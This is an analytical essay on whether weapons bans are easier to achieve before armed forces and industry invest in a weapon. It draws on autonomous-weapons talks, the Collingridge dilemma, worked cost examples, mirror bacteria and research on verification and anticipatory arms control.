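# Why weapons prohibitions are easier before militaries and industries invest

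## The claim and how to test it

A weapons prohibition is an agreement among states to give up a particular kind of weapon or a way of using it. Examples include the agreements on exploding bullets (in 1868), poison gas, anti-personnel landmines and lasers that permanently blind. Such agreements remain unusual. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts at arms control from antiquity onwards and found that states mostly compete in military technology without any agreement, formal or tacit, to restrain them.

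Campaigners and scholars often cite timing to explain the few weapons bans that have succeeded. They argue that a weapon is easiest to ban before soldiers have trained with it, budgets include it and companies earn money from it.

### Who makes the claim, and in what form

The most prominent current use of the argument concerns autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than a human decision. On 12 November 2026, four days before a treaty conference in Geneva, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots issued a joint statement. In the statement (Human Rights Watch, 2026), Amnesty's Carolyn Horn urged governments to open negotiations before the systems become "entrenched in military practice". Pope Leo XIV and several humanitarian groups have pressed for speed for much the same reason, according to ABC News'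 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The argument also applies to industry. In a Human Rights Watch (2022) release, researcher Bonnie Docherty warned that stalled talks give developers time to perfect the technology and make it commercially viable. Some arms control scholars now extend the reasoning to artificial intelligence in general. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, describe AI laboratories as able to alter global security faster than governments can design rules. The Arms Control Association, which published the article in its magazine, summed up their aim as shaping the technology before choices made today constrain later ones.

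Early bans are easier because a state only has to forgo a weapon it does not yet have. Under a later ban, it has to give up a weapon that it relies on for its security and that, Scharre and Lamberth add, may have advocates inside its own bureaucracy. This is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology is easy to change while its harms are unknown and hard to change once they are known.

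The other half is a problem for the claim, because governments may see no reason to act against a weapon that has not been built. The best answer so far is in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post by the researcher Neil Renic on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Renic argued that the best time to prohibit a weapon is when people expect a battle-ready version soon but nobody has used it yet, a period he called the "viability window". Before then, governments dismiss the problem as science fiction, and afterwards the first users have an advantage to protect.

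In its strongest form, the claim is that the chance of a ban rises as a weapon becomes believable, then falls as armed forces take it up. This is hard to test because a supporter can explain a failed early attempt as too early and a failed late one as too late, so no failure counts against the theory. A fair test requires choosing the marker of the window beforehand, whether that is the first offer for sale, the first order or the first use in combat. Renic left open which of these would matter for autonomous weapons.

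### Easier in what sense?

"Easier to ban" can mean that negotiators agree on a text more readily (adoption), that more of the holders join it (participation), or that the holders then do what they promised (restraint). A holder is a state that already possesses the weapon or has a serious programme to build it. A ban often succeeds in one of these senses and fails in another, but evidence for one is often quoted as though it settled the others.

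Autonomous weapons show how adoption and participation can differ. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 nations backed the push for regulation at the November 2026 conference. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. The supporters could successfully adopt a treaty among themselves, but it would leave out three major military powers. Scharre and Lamberth cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that it is hard to call a ban successful if nearly every state ratifies it except those that make or use the weapon.

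They judge agreements by restraint, so an agreement succeeds only if it changes states' development of a weapon, how much of it they produce, how they deploy it or whether they use it. Restraint can occur without a treaty, and their example is the United States and the Soviet Union declining to pursue neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons. It can also fail among states that joined a treaty. The 1899 declaration on gas covered projectiles but not canisters, and Germany exploited the gap in the First World War. Restraint can also lapse, as with New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear forces and expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight (Uppsala University, 2026).

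The ICRC post makes the more hopeful suggestion that a ban could stigmatise autonomous weapons even if the United States and Russia refused to sign. If so, a ban with weak participation might still produce some restraint. One can check this by watching how states outside the ban behave rather than by counting signatures.

It is also hard to measure whether an early ban worked. If negotiators act before anyone has a serious programme, they don't have to persuade states that already hold the weapon to join, so full participation is easier to get. If nobody builds the weapon afterwards, the treaty may have prevented it, or nobody may have planned to build it anyway.

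### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The forum affects which of the three measures is hardest to meet. Much of the recent argument about timing has taken place in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in October 1980 and which entered into force in 1983. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, describes the treaty's purpose as banning or restricting weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately.

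The CCW itself contains only general provisions, and the rules on specific weapons are in separate protocols. According to UNMAS (the UN's mine action service), the drafters chose this structure to keep the treaty flexible. A protocol on a new weapon can be added without reopening the rest. States join each protocol separately, so you can't tell which weapons a state has renounced just from its being a party to the CCW. In June 2024 UNODA listed 127 parties to the convention, of which 120 had accepted Protocol I, on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and 110 had accepted Protocol IV, on blinding lasers.

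The parties review the convention every five years, and UNODA lists the sixth review conference in 2021 and the seventh in 2026. Expert groups do the preparatory work between conferences. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) quotes the mandate of the group on autonomous weapons, which was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Governments could therefore discuss what a treaty might contain without committing to one. The 2026 conference gave the experts two more years and left open whether the result will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

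The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. This makes adoption harder there than in forums that decide by majority vote. Every party present that holds the weapon has at least let an adopted protocol pass, but some may not have joined it, and the figures for each protocol show the difference. When a protocol fails, a single government may be the cause, so we can infer little about what the others would have accepted.

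### What an agreement restricts

States can intervene during a weapon's research and development, production, stockpiling, or use in war. They can also try to keep the underlying technology from spreading, which is the aim of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Rules differ in form as well as in the stage they target.

A ban prohibits the weapon outright. The landmine and cluster munition treaties, for example, prohibit making and keeping the weapons as well as using them. A numerical limit lets states keep the weapon up to a ceiling, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for large warships. A rule on use forbids using the weapon against certain targets or in certain circumstances, without limiting what states may own. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and bombing aircraft took this form, and Scharre and Lamberth found that in wartime states widened their attacks to the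 forbidden targets.

Existing investment is a bigger obstacle to some of these measures than to others. A ban on production and stocks requires a state to close factories and empty depots. A rule on use leaves them in place, so a state that holds the weapon gives up little by signing and can abandon the rule quickly. A ceiling may suit such a state very well, because it limits a rival's forces and spares everyone the expense of an arms race. Washington and Moscow concluded several nuclear agreements long after both had built enormous arsenals. Neither gave up nuclear weapons, so these agreements don't refute the claim that prohibitions are easier early. Finding that arms control worked late is different from finding that a prohibition did.

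### What counts as investment

Investment here means the money, production lines, trained users and doctrine (an armed force's settled teaching on how it fights) that states and companies have committed to a weapon. Some of these are harder to reverse than others. Money already spent is gone whether or not a ban follows, so it gives no reason on its own to refuse one. A government that signs a ban faces future losses, because it must cancel contracts and find other ways to do the weapon's tasks.

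If a ministry has only one laboratory and a few prototypes of a weapon, accepting a ban means that the laboratory loses its funding and some engineers move to other projects, but no military plans have to change. If the same weapon has been in service for twenty years and the army relies on it to hold a border with fewer troops, accepting the ban means buying a substitute, retraining units, rewriting plans and perhaps reassuring allies who built their own plans around it. Both states have invested in the weapon, but only the second would be immediately weaker without it. This difference may not show up in a budget total, because an expensive research programme can leave no unit dependent on the weapon, while a cheap mine can be central to a country's defence.

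Renic's research project, according to an Oxford University seminar notice, separates regulation before any use in battle, regulation while a weapon is new and in limited use, and regulation after long and wide use. An early ban, meaning one that states agree to before wide military use, falls in either of the first two periods. Autonomous weapons seem to have left the first period, but a ban now would still be early, though not by much. ABC News reported that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but have not been widely rolled out.

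### The rival explanation

Early bans may instead succeed because they mostly cover weapons that militaries had little interest in. The deciding factor would then be military utility, which is how much a weapon adds to a force's ability to reach its aims, compared with the available substitutes. If a weapon adds almost nothing, governments can renounce it as easily after building it as before.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose a state gains 5 units from a ban, because its rivals also give up the weapon and everyone avoids some suffering and expense. The state loses whatever the weapon adds over its substitutes. If it has already invested, it loses another 3 units by undoing that commitment. It accepts the ban when the gain exceeds the total loss.

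| What the weapon adds | Before investment | After investment |
|---|---|---|
| Little (1 unit) | Loses 1: accepts | Loses 4: accepts |
| A moderate amount (3 units) | Loses 3: accepts | Loses 6: refuses |
| A great deal (9 units) | Loses 9: refuses | Loses 12: refuses |

Timing changes the outcome only in the middle row, where the weapon is moderately useful. A campaign to ban the useless weapon succeeds and a campaign to ban the very useful one fails, whether it starts before or after investment. So the claim about investment can be true but matter for only a limited set of weapons.

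The historical record will also tend to exaggerate the advantage of early bans. Armed forces rarely mass-produce weapons they have no use for, so a useless weapon usually stays a prototype, and any ban on it will be early. Useful weapons enter service quickly, often before campaigners try to ban them. A tally would therefore show early bans succeeding and late bans failing even if prior investment made bans no harder to achieve.

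The informative cases break this pattern. German troops in the First World War carried a bayonet with a saw-toothed back for cutting wood. After reports that British and French soldiers were torturing and killing the men they caught with it, Germany withdrew it mid-war without a treaty. The weapon was already in service, but it had only marginal value. By contrast, states tried to restrict bombing from the air while aircraft were primitive, and the restraint did not last once bombing's military value was plain. Both cases, which Scharre and Lamberth recount, suggest that a weapon's usefulness matters more than the timing of a ban. They don't settle much by themselves, because the bayonet was one country's decision under threat of reprisal, and Scharre and Lamberth think that limits on aircraft might have fared better as a complete ban than as rules about targets.

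Scharre and Lamberth also accept the rival explanation only in part. They rank military value as the most important influence on whether states want arms control, but they call it an oversimplification to say that no useful weapon can be banned. Their main example is gas. The threat of it alone forces enemy troops to fight in masks and protective clothing, which slows them and worsens their aim, but most states have refrained from using it.

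Another difficulty is that a weapon's utility changes over time. When a weapon is new, nobody can be sure how valuable it is, and that uncertainty could equally make a government more willing to renounce it or more anxious to keep the option. Once a force has adopted the weapon, training and doctrine make it more useful to that force, so part of its utility then comes from the investment itself.

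### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory and formal models can show whether the claim follows from stated assumptions, and for which governments. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil argues that anticipatory control appeals only to unusually far-sighted states that expect to lose an early lead. If that is right, early bans are not an easy option for most governments. A model cannot show how many real governments resemble the ones in it, so Canfil turns to two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and to data on anticipatory agreements since 1850.

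Datasets show how often a pattern holds, which a single case cannot. But selection and hindsight can bias them. A list of agreements leaves out proposals that failed in committee, and a researcher who scores a weapon's utility decades later already knows whether armies went on to want it.

Case histories show the order of events. If a government cancelled its weapons programme before it backed a ban, low interest in the weapon may explain both decisions. If it fought the ban until the text changed, the change shows what it was protecting. However, there are few cases, and the best known are famous partly because of how they ended, so they may not be representative.

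Budget papers and lobbying records show who resisted and what they stood to lose. They are better evidence of effort than of influence, since a company may lobby hard for an outcome its government wanted anyway. Negotiating records have a similar weakness, because delegates state official positions, and a state giving up a weapon it never valued has good reason to describe the decision as humanitarian. Observers of a current campaign, such as the one on autonomous weapons, can record their predictions before they know the result, but the campaign provides no evidence yet about restraint under a treaty, because no treaty exists.

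Nobody has a case in which the same governments considered banning the same weapon both before and after militaries and industries invested in it. Blinding lasers come fairly close, because governments dismissed a ban for almost a decade before agreeing to one in 1995. But the lasers had changed in the meantime, and by the end companies were preparing to sell them.

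## Theory: the Collingridge dilemma and how investment creates resistance

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if it knows about the harm and can still change the technology. He thought that societies rarely met both conditions at once.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy 1996) retells Collingridge's main example, the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Those harms are now obvious, but cars are much harder to change. According to Collingridge, technologies become entrenched because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

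Campaigners for early bans usually rely on Collingridge's point about entrenchment, but a government that rejects a ban for lack of evidence can cite his point about missing information just as fairly. Renic observed that participants in the talks on autonomous weapons paid much less attention to the missing information than to entrenchment.

### Keeping technologies correctable

Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable. He didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem, so he advised people to make choices that are easy to correct. A choice is easy to correct, or "corrigible", if people can discover a mistake and undo the damage quickly and cheaply.

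Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list related advice, such as keeping alternatives available and preferring low fixed costs when the cost of correction is unknown. Collingridge distrusted technologies that take a long time to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the American space shuttle.

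An army that took this advice would buy a new weapon in small batches, keep older equipment in service and avoid creating units that can do nothing without the weapon. The country could then give it up fairly easily if it proved abhorrent. This approach is an alternative to banning a weapon before it exists, but military competition makes it hard to follow. Collingridge thought that competition, including between states, narrows the options people consider until all the rivals are trying to perfect the same technology.

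Croy's main objection is that correctability costs money, and nobody can tell in advance how much of it is worth paying for. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they also could not estimate the cost of monitoring it. If the mistakes turn out to be trivial, the money spent on flexibility is wasted. Croy also thought we are less ignorant than the dilemma implies. People in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could predict those of the first cars, and many technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late.

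Weapons often fall in that middle ground, because their designers know from the start what the weapons are meant to do to a human body. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, argue that much modern research has a purpose from the outset, so people can debate that purpose without waiting for the consequences. Knowing that a laser is built to blind people is enough to start a debate about banning it. Knowing the purpose helps less with autonomous weapons because, as Renic notes, some people expect them to protect civilians better, while others see them as a threat to the moral and legal standards of war.

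Late control can also work. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but doesn't make control impossible. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road and reduced their emissions later, which they could do because the pollutants were familiar, even where the technology was new. But a company that has to make cleaner cars can still sell cars, whereas a weapons ban removes the product altogether and so leaves less room for compromise.

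### How a weapon gains defenders

A weapon starts to become entrenched when armed forces plan around it. Once it works reliably, staff officers write plans that assume it will be available, and instructors train recruits to use it. The force then buys vehicles to carry it and sensors to aim it. A ban would disrupt the plans, the training and the use of this equipment.

The economist Brian Arthur traced lock-in to advantages that grow as a technology spreads. Production gets cheaper, users get better with practice, people come to expect the technology to last, and each user benefits when others use it too. The last advantage applies to allies who share ammunition and spare parts.

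As an army adopts a new weapon, it loses the substitutes. The army retires its older equipment, the manufacturer closes the production line for that equipment, and the people who knew how to fight without the new weapon leave. A weapon's military utility depends on the available substitutes, so the new weapon's utility rises even if the weapon has not improved.

Careers and jobs also come to depend on the weapon. Officers win promotion by commanding the units that use it, engineers specialise in it, and some towns rely on the factory for work. When a government wants advice about giving up the weapon, many of the best-informed people are those who work on it. Collingridge had a similar worry about technical experts, who he thought were too optimistic and too ready to serve the large organisations that employ them.

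These people also find it easier to organise than the people whom a ban would protect. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. In a large group, everyone can leave the work to someone else. An arms maker that would lose its main contract has good reason to hire lobbyists, though only lobbying records can show how hard such companies fight. The soldiers and civilians whom a ban would protect in future wars don't yet know who they are, and many live in other countries.

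*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the same imbalance in innovation generally, where benefits tend to be concrete, immediate and private while harms are diffuse, delayed and shared. Government institutions can make this imbalance worse. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argued that fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions that govern them lock each other in, which slows the spread of alternatives despite their apparent advantages. A procurement office set up to buy and maintain one kind of weapon could have a similar effect.

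Some of this resistance reflects a real loss to the country, because a country that has planned around a weapon and let the substitutes lapse is weaker without it. Other resistance comes from people who would lose jobs or contracts, losses that don't by themselves make the country harder to defend. A government worried about its defences will want a replacement for the weapon, but one worried about a factory town may accept compensation.

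### Why past spending matters

A rational government ignores money it cannot get back. Ministers may still refuse to scrap an expensive missile because they don't want to admit the waste, but the claim that weapons are easier to prohibit before militaries and industries invest doesn't depend on this mistake.

A government that bans a weapon before it enters service saves the money it would still have to pay for it, but a government that bans it afterwards saves only the cost of maintenance. Past spending matters because the government doesn't have to spend that money again to keep the weapon.

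In this invented example, a weapon is worth 10 units more to a state over its service life than the older equipment. It costs 6 units to develop and build and 1 unit to run. A ban that rivals also obey is worth 5 units to the state, because the state won't have to face their version of the weapon.

| | Before fielding | After fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Military value lost | 10 | 10 |
| Building costs saved | −6 | 0 |
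| Running costs saved | −1 | −1 |
| Cost of restoring older equipment | 0 | 2 |
| **Total loss from the ban** | **3** | **11** |
| Gain from the ban | 5 | 5 |
| Decision | Accepts | Refuses |

The state behaves rationally in both columns. It would refuse the late ban even if restoring the older equipment cost nothing, because it would still lose 9 units to gain 5.

The example also suggests that a late ban can become easier again when the weapon wears out. If the state had to spend 7 units on a refit to keep the weapon in service, accepting the ban would save that amount. The state's loss would fall to 4, and it would accept.

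Now suppose nobody knows whether the weapon will work. It is equally likely to be worth 20 units or nothing, so its average value is still 10. The gain from a ban is uncertain too, because a useless weapon is no threat in a rival's hands. The ban is worth 10 units if the weapon works and nothing if it doesn't, so its average value is still 5.

If the state had to commit to building the weapon before knowing whether it worked, it would still accept a ban, because it would expect to give up 3 units and gain 5. But states can usually test a weapon first. Suppose the test is free. If the weapon works, the state builds it and gains 13 units. If it fails, the state stops and loses nothing. The chance to test before deciding is therefore worth 6.5 units on average, which is more than the 5 units the state expects from the ban, so it refuses.

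Uncertainty has this effect only when the range of outcomes is wide. If the weapon were going to be worth either 14 units or 6, the chance to test it would be worth only 3.5 units, and the state would still accept an early ban.

Waiting for the test also affects which bans succeed. If the weapon works, the state refuses a ban even before building anything, because it would give up 13 units to gain 10. If the weapon fails, the state loses nothing by signing. The only weapons banned are therefore those that didn't work, as the rival explanation predicts. The example assumes that no rival can hide a programme, which models of bargaining under secrecy do not.

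Early campaigns have other weaknesses. A weapon that has never been used has no victims, so campaigners have no survivors who can tell governments about their injuries. They also have no proof of harm, so opponents can dismiss their forecasts as speculation. Olson's argument therefore applies to both sides, since there are not yet any companies that depend on the weapon or injured people with a strong reason to organise against it. These weaknesses mainly affect adoption, because governments see little reason to begin negotiating.

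### Preventive arms control

German researchers tried to supply the missing information by assessing weapons still in development. Kumst, in *The Case for Preventive Arms Control*, traces the idea to a study in the late 1990s by the German parliament's technology assessment office and to work at several peace research institutes. Cold War treaties had mostly limited the number of existing weapons, and these researchers wanted arms control to cover research and development as well.

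As Kumst describes it, an advanced state would set up a board of scientists from several disciplines to follow civilian and military research. The board would identify possible weapons, estimate how close each one was to being ready, and assess how it might affect war prevention, the damage war causes, costs, sustainable development and humanitarian security. The government would weigh these effects against the military's legitimate interest in better equipment, and decide on each weapon before the armed forces became committed to it.

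In *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, the physicist Altmann (2020) gives the highest priority to preventing war. He asks whether a technology could start an arms race, make a crisis between opponents less stable, or undermine existing arms control or the laws of war. He also asks whether it could harm people and the environment in peacetime. He hoped that preventing future weapons would make it easier to cut existing ones.

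Altmann finds preventive elements in the treaties on nuclear testing, the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. But he concedes that military technology in general did not slow down, probably because states that felt threatened trusted their own strength more than cooperation. He estimates that the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of world spending on military research and development. Preventive arms control would therefore have to persuade the country that had invested most in staying ahead.

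Better information may not help with that. If a board of scientists reports that a weapon would upset the military balance, it also tells the government that the weapon is powerful. Kumst's model of a preventive ban is the 1995 agreement on blinding lasers, weapons that by his own account would have added little military value, so the case can't show whether the method would work on a weapon that armed forces badly wanted.

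### Mirror bacteria

In a recent case outside weapons, scientists asked for restraint on mirror bacteria before anyone could build them. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth mostly uses one of them. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned that such bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants, as Common Dreams reported. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, they called for a moratorium and a public discussion of whether and how to pursue the research.

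The same briefing says that mirror life is not yet feasible, and that some scientists put it more than ten years and a great deal of money away. Think Global Health adds that nobody has managed to start up even an ordinary bacterium from entirely nonliving parts. The clearest benefit of mirror bacteria would be to produce mirror molecules for medicines, but the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) points out that chemists can already make these molecules. Little would therefore be lost by giving up mirror bacteria, both because nobody has invested much in them and because they would add little. This makes it impossible to tell which of the two reasons explains any restraint.

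Unlike most weapons, mirror bacteria could harm the country that made them as badly as any other. Collingridge's remedy also offers little help, because nobody could easily undo the release of an organism that spreads. His own reasoning would therefore support stopping before there is proof of harm.

Scientists also have better means of control at this stage than later. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that public funders can attach conditions to research, and that researchers in a small field know one another. In the 1970s, biologists paused early recombinant DNA experiments, which combined genetic material from different sources, and resumed them under tighter safety rules.

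The response to the warning has been limited so far. *Danger in the mirror*, an article in The Biologist, describes a statement from a 2025 biotechnology conference that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But the British research funder UKRI only added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse, and the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that no moratorium followed at once. The subject was still under discussion in 2026, when the National Academies published *Mirror Image Biology*, the proceedings of a workshop on it.

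Some objections concern the evidence. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one scientist's complaint that the discussion had neglected the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs that might help. Other objections concern timing. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the molecular biologist Ting Zhu describes mirror organisms as far beyond present-day science. He and others think it is too early to call for a broad moratorium on early-stage research.

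Zhu's laboratory makes mirror-image peptides and other molecules, so a broad moratorium could affect work it already does. According to BBC Science Focus, the concern is that progress on mirror molecules will combine with separate efforts to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Scientists have already invested laboratories and careers in both fields. Restraint is easier if it covers only the finished organism, and gets harder as it extends to the research that could lead there.

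A professional stake does not always lead people to object. Adamala and Glass work in the field that makes artificial cells, yet they concluded in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria were not worth the risk. It is too early to credit the warning with stopping anyone, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in the time since.

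## Models and datasets: when rival states restrict a weapon early

In the worked examples above, each state could see what its rivals were doing, but real governments hide their weapons research. Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks this secrecy helps explain why most arms control covers weapons that at least one side already has. Canfil thinks the inability to foresee every harmful technology is only part of the explanation, because states have sometimes restricted weapons in advance.

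### How secrecy delays a deal

In Canfil's formal model of learning, a state that leads in a new technology keeps its work secret so that rivals can't copy it. But secrecy also makes it hard for anyone to judge who is ahead and by how much. By the time the leader learns that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually in service or close to it, and the leader gets drawn into a competition it cannot win.

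The numbers in this example are invented and are not Canfil's. Suppose the leader gains 10 units if it alone fields the weapon. If a rival matches it, the leader loses 6 units, 4 spent on building the weapon and 2 because both sides have it. An early ban leaves the leader where it started, at zero.

If the leader thinks a rival has a 30% chance of matching it, the leader expects to gain 5.2 units by going ahead, so it refuses the ban. It would accept only if it put the rival's chance above 62.5%. If the rival does match it, a ban would then remove the loss of 2 units, but the leader would have to spend 3 units on retraining and replacement equipment. It refuses again, and ends up 6 units worse off than if it had accepted the early ban.

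The leading state rejects an early ban because it expects to stay ahead, and a late ban because its forces have come to depend on the weapon. It would give up less under an early ban, but such a ban appeals only to a leading state that already doubts its lead will last, which is the unusually far-sighted state in Canfil's argument.

In an earlier version of the theory, the difficulty arose inside governments. As Canfil described it for a Harvard seminar, leaders who know little about a possible weapon depend on competing groups of advisers, each with its own bureaucratic reasons for wanting research to speed up or slow down. A leader pessimistic about the future may accept an early ban as a hedge. Waiting brings better information, but a rival that learns to use the technology in the meantime may no longer want to negotiate.

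Canfil tested that version on four "exotic" Cold War technologies, using newly declassified records from seven archives. He found that a government's private view of a weapon's value could lead it to support an early ban even without trust, verification or public pressure. This finding partly supports the rival explanation, but timing would still matter if governments have the most doubts about a weapon while it is new.

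Canfil also said that early bans are far more common than even supporters of arms control have suggested. The May 2026 revision uses new data on anticipatory agreements since 1850, which he says support the theory. Its abstract gives no totals and describes arms control as mostly concerned with existing technologies. That is consistent with his claim, since early bans could be more common than people think and still be a minority.

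### Weather weapons and deep-sea launchers

The revised paper's two case studies are weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. The United States seeded clouds to change the weather during the Vietnam War. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can Solar Geoengineering Be Used as a Weapon* (2024), this led to the Environmental Modification Convention, which restricts hostile uses of such techniques. States adopted the convention in 1976 and began signing it in 1977.

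The convention was early in that few armed forces had used the weather as a weapon. But the United States had already tried cloud seeding in a war, so it was giving up something it had developed. The case would be good evidence for the timing claim if American commanders had valued cloud seeding and would have come to depend on it. If they had found it disappointing, the case would fit the rival explanation better.

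Scharre and Lamberth count the convention as a success. It has no inspection system, although a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. In *Geoengineering and Security in the Indo-Pacific*, Allen argues that the convention is too vague and too weakly enforced to govern modern geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale changes to the climate). A vague treaty without inspections probably did little to restrain a state that badly wanted the weapon.

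The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids states to place nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor. It does not cover missiles on submarines, so the nuclear powers could still launch from under the sea, and fixed launchers on the seabed may have added little. Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on taking weapons into new places, such as Antarctica and the moon, held only when the line was clear and the weapons would have had little military value there.

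### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Even when two states want a ban, each has to check that the other is obeying it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined how the technology itself affects this problem. They compared the main kinds of weapons states have used since the industrial revolution, along with the vehicles and delivery systems that carry them. Their list has 24 technologies, five of which appear twice because they changed so much over time, for a total of 29 episodes.

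Vaynman and Volpe score each technology on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. This depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions are developed separately, how states deploy them, and how quickly a state can turn one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones.

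They also score "integration", which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Integration tends to rise as each additional unit gets cheaper. It is the closest proxy for investment in their data, though it measures breadth of use rather than spending.

Inspection is riskier for a state when its armed forces and civilian industry widely use a weapon's technology, because inspectors learn about more than the banned weapon. If two states banned armed drones and let each other's inspectors into their drone factories and bases, the inspectors might discover weaknesses that other military drones share, or see unrelated weapons stored nearby. In a civilian factory, they might learn how much military equipment the country could produce in a war, which would help an enemy choose targets. They could also take home trade secrets, such as the design of a power system.

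These two scores give four groups. The counts in this table come from Vaynman and Volpe's list of results.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: agreements in 2 of 2 episodes | Inspections reveal too much: agreements in 16 of 16 |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Cheating is hard to detect: agreements in 3 of 6 | Both problems at once: agreements in 1 of 5 |

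Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement in this group is the 1972 convention on biological weapons, which has no system for verifying compliance.

States still reached agreements on widely used technologies when outsiders could recognise the military version. They relied on their own intelligence services, as they did with the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, or limited where and when inspectors could go. However, Vaynman and Volpe count many kinds of agreement, including caps on numbers and limits that victors imposed on defeated countries, so their results are better evidence of whether states can design some form of control than of whether they can ban a weapon.

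Nuclear technology shows why the range of a technology's uses should be considered separately from the money spent on it. States spent huge sums on nuclear technology, but its uses stayed narrow. Its facilities were mostly isolated from other military and economic activity, so an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no concern about exposing other parts of the country's defences. Vaynman and Volpe think this isolation helps explain why many states accepted intrusive inspections under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

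Space weapons are some of the best evidence for the timing claim. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence agencies were confident they could spot an orbiting bomb. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty therefore banned weapons of mass destruction in orbit without setting up an inspection system. During the 1970s, satellites took on many more military and commercial tasks, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

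The United States and the Soviet Union failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian systems. By then, agreement had become harder partly because both countries used space for so many other purposes.

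Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier to limit after the superpowers had spent years building them. In 1964 the two countries discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States asked to inspect both missile and space sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and used well-known launch centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

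Three of the five technologies that appear twice (space technology, drones and biotechnology) moved into the dead zone as they spread. The other two, rockets and firearms, became easier to tell from their civilian versions, and agreements on them came only in their later periods. Delay often makes verification harder, but the effect depends on whether military and civilian versions grow more or less alike as the technology matures.

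Motor vehicles are a weak supporting case. Vaynman and Volpe count the absence of any agreement on them as strong support for the theory, although few governments would have gained from one. They left out components such as engines and semiconductors because states had little reason to restrict them, and counting them would have made the theory look stronger than it was. The same objection seems to apply to motor vehicles.

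Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too, because its military uses are hard to see from outside and it is likely to spread through both armed forces and the economy. They suggest regulating what states do with such technologies rather than which ones they own, but other states can then respond only after the harm has happened.

### Criteria drawn from past bans

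Other scholars have studied past attempts to regulate weapons to find what the successes had in common. The legal scholar Sean Watts proposed six criteria for judging whether a weapon is easy or hard to regulate, and Crootof, who studied bans in particular, proposed eight. This table follows Scharre and Lamberth's summary of both.

| Subject | Watts | Crootof |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effective weapons resist regulation | Weapons of proven utility resist bans, and so do weapons that are the only means to an end |
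| Age and spread | New weapons have a mixed record; widely deployed weapons resist regulation | No separate factor |
| Harm | Weapons resist regulation if doctors can treat the wounds by existing methods | Bans are likelier if a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, or if it is inherently indiscriminate |
| Politics | Powerful states try to restrict weapons that upset the existing order; notoriety can help a restriction | Public campaigns may help but are far from decisive; success also depends on how many states support the ban and which ones |
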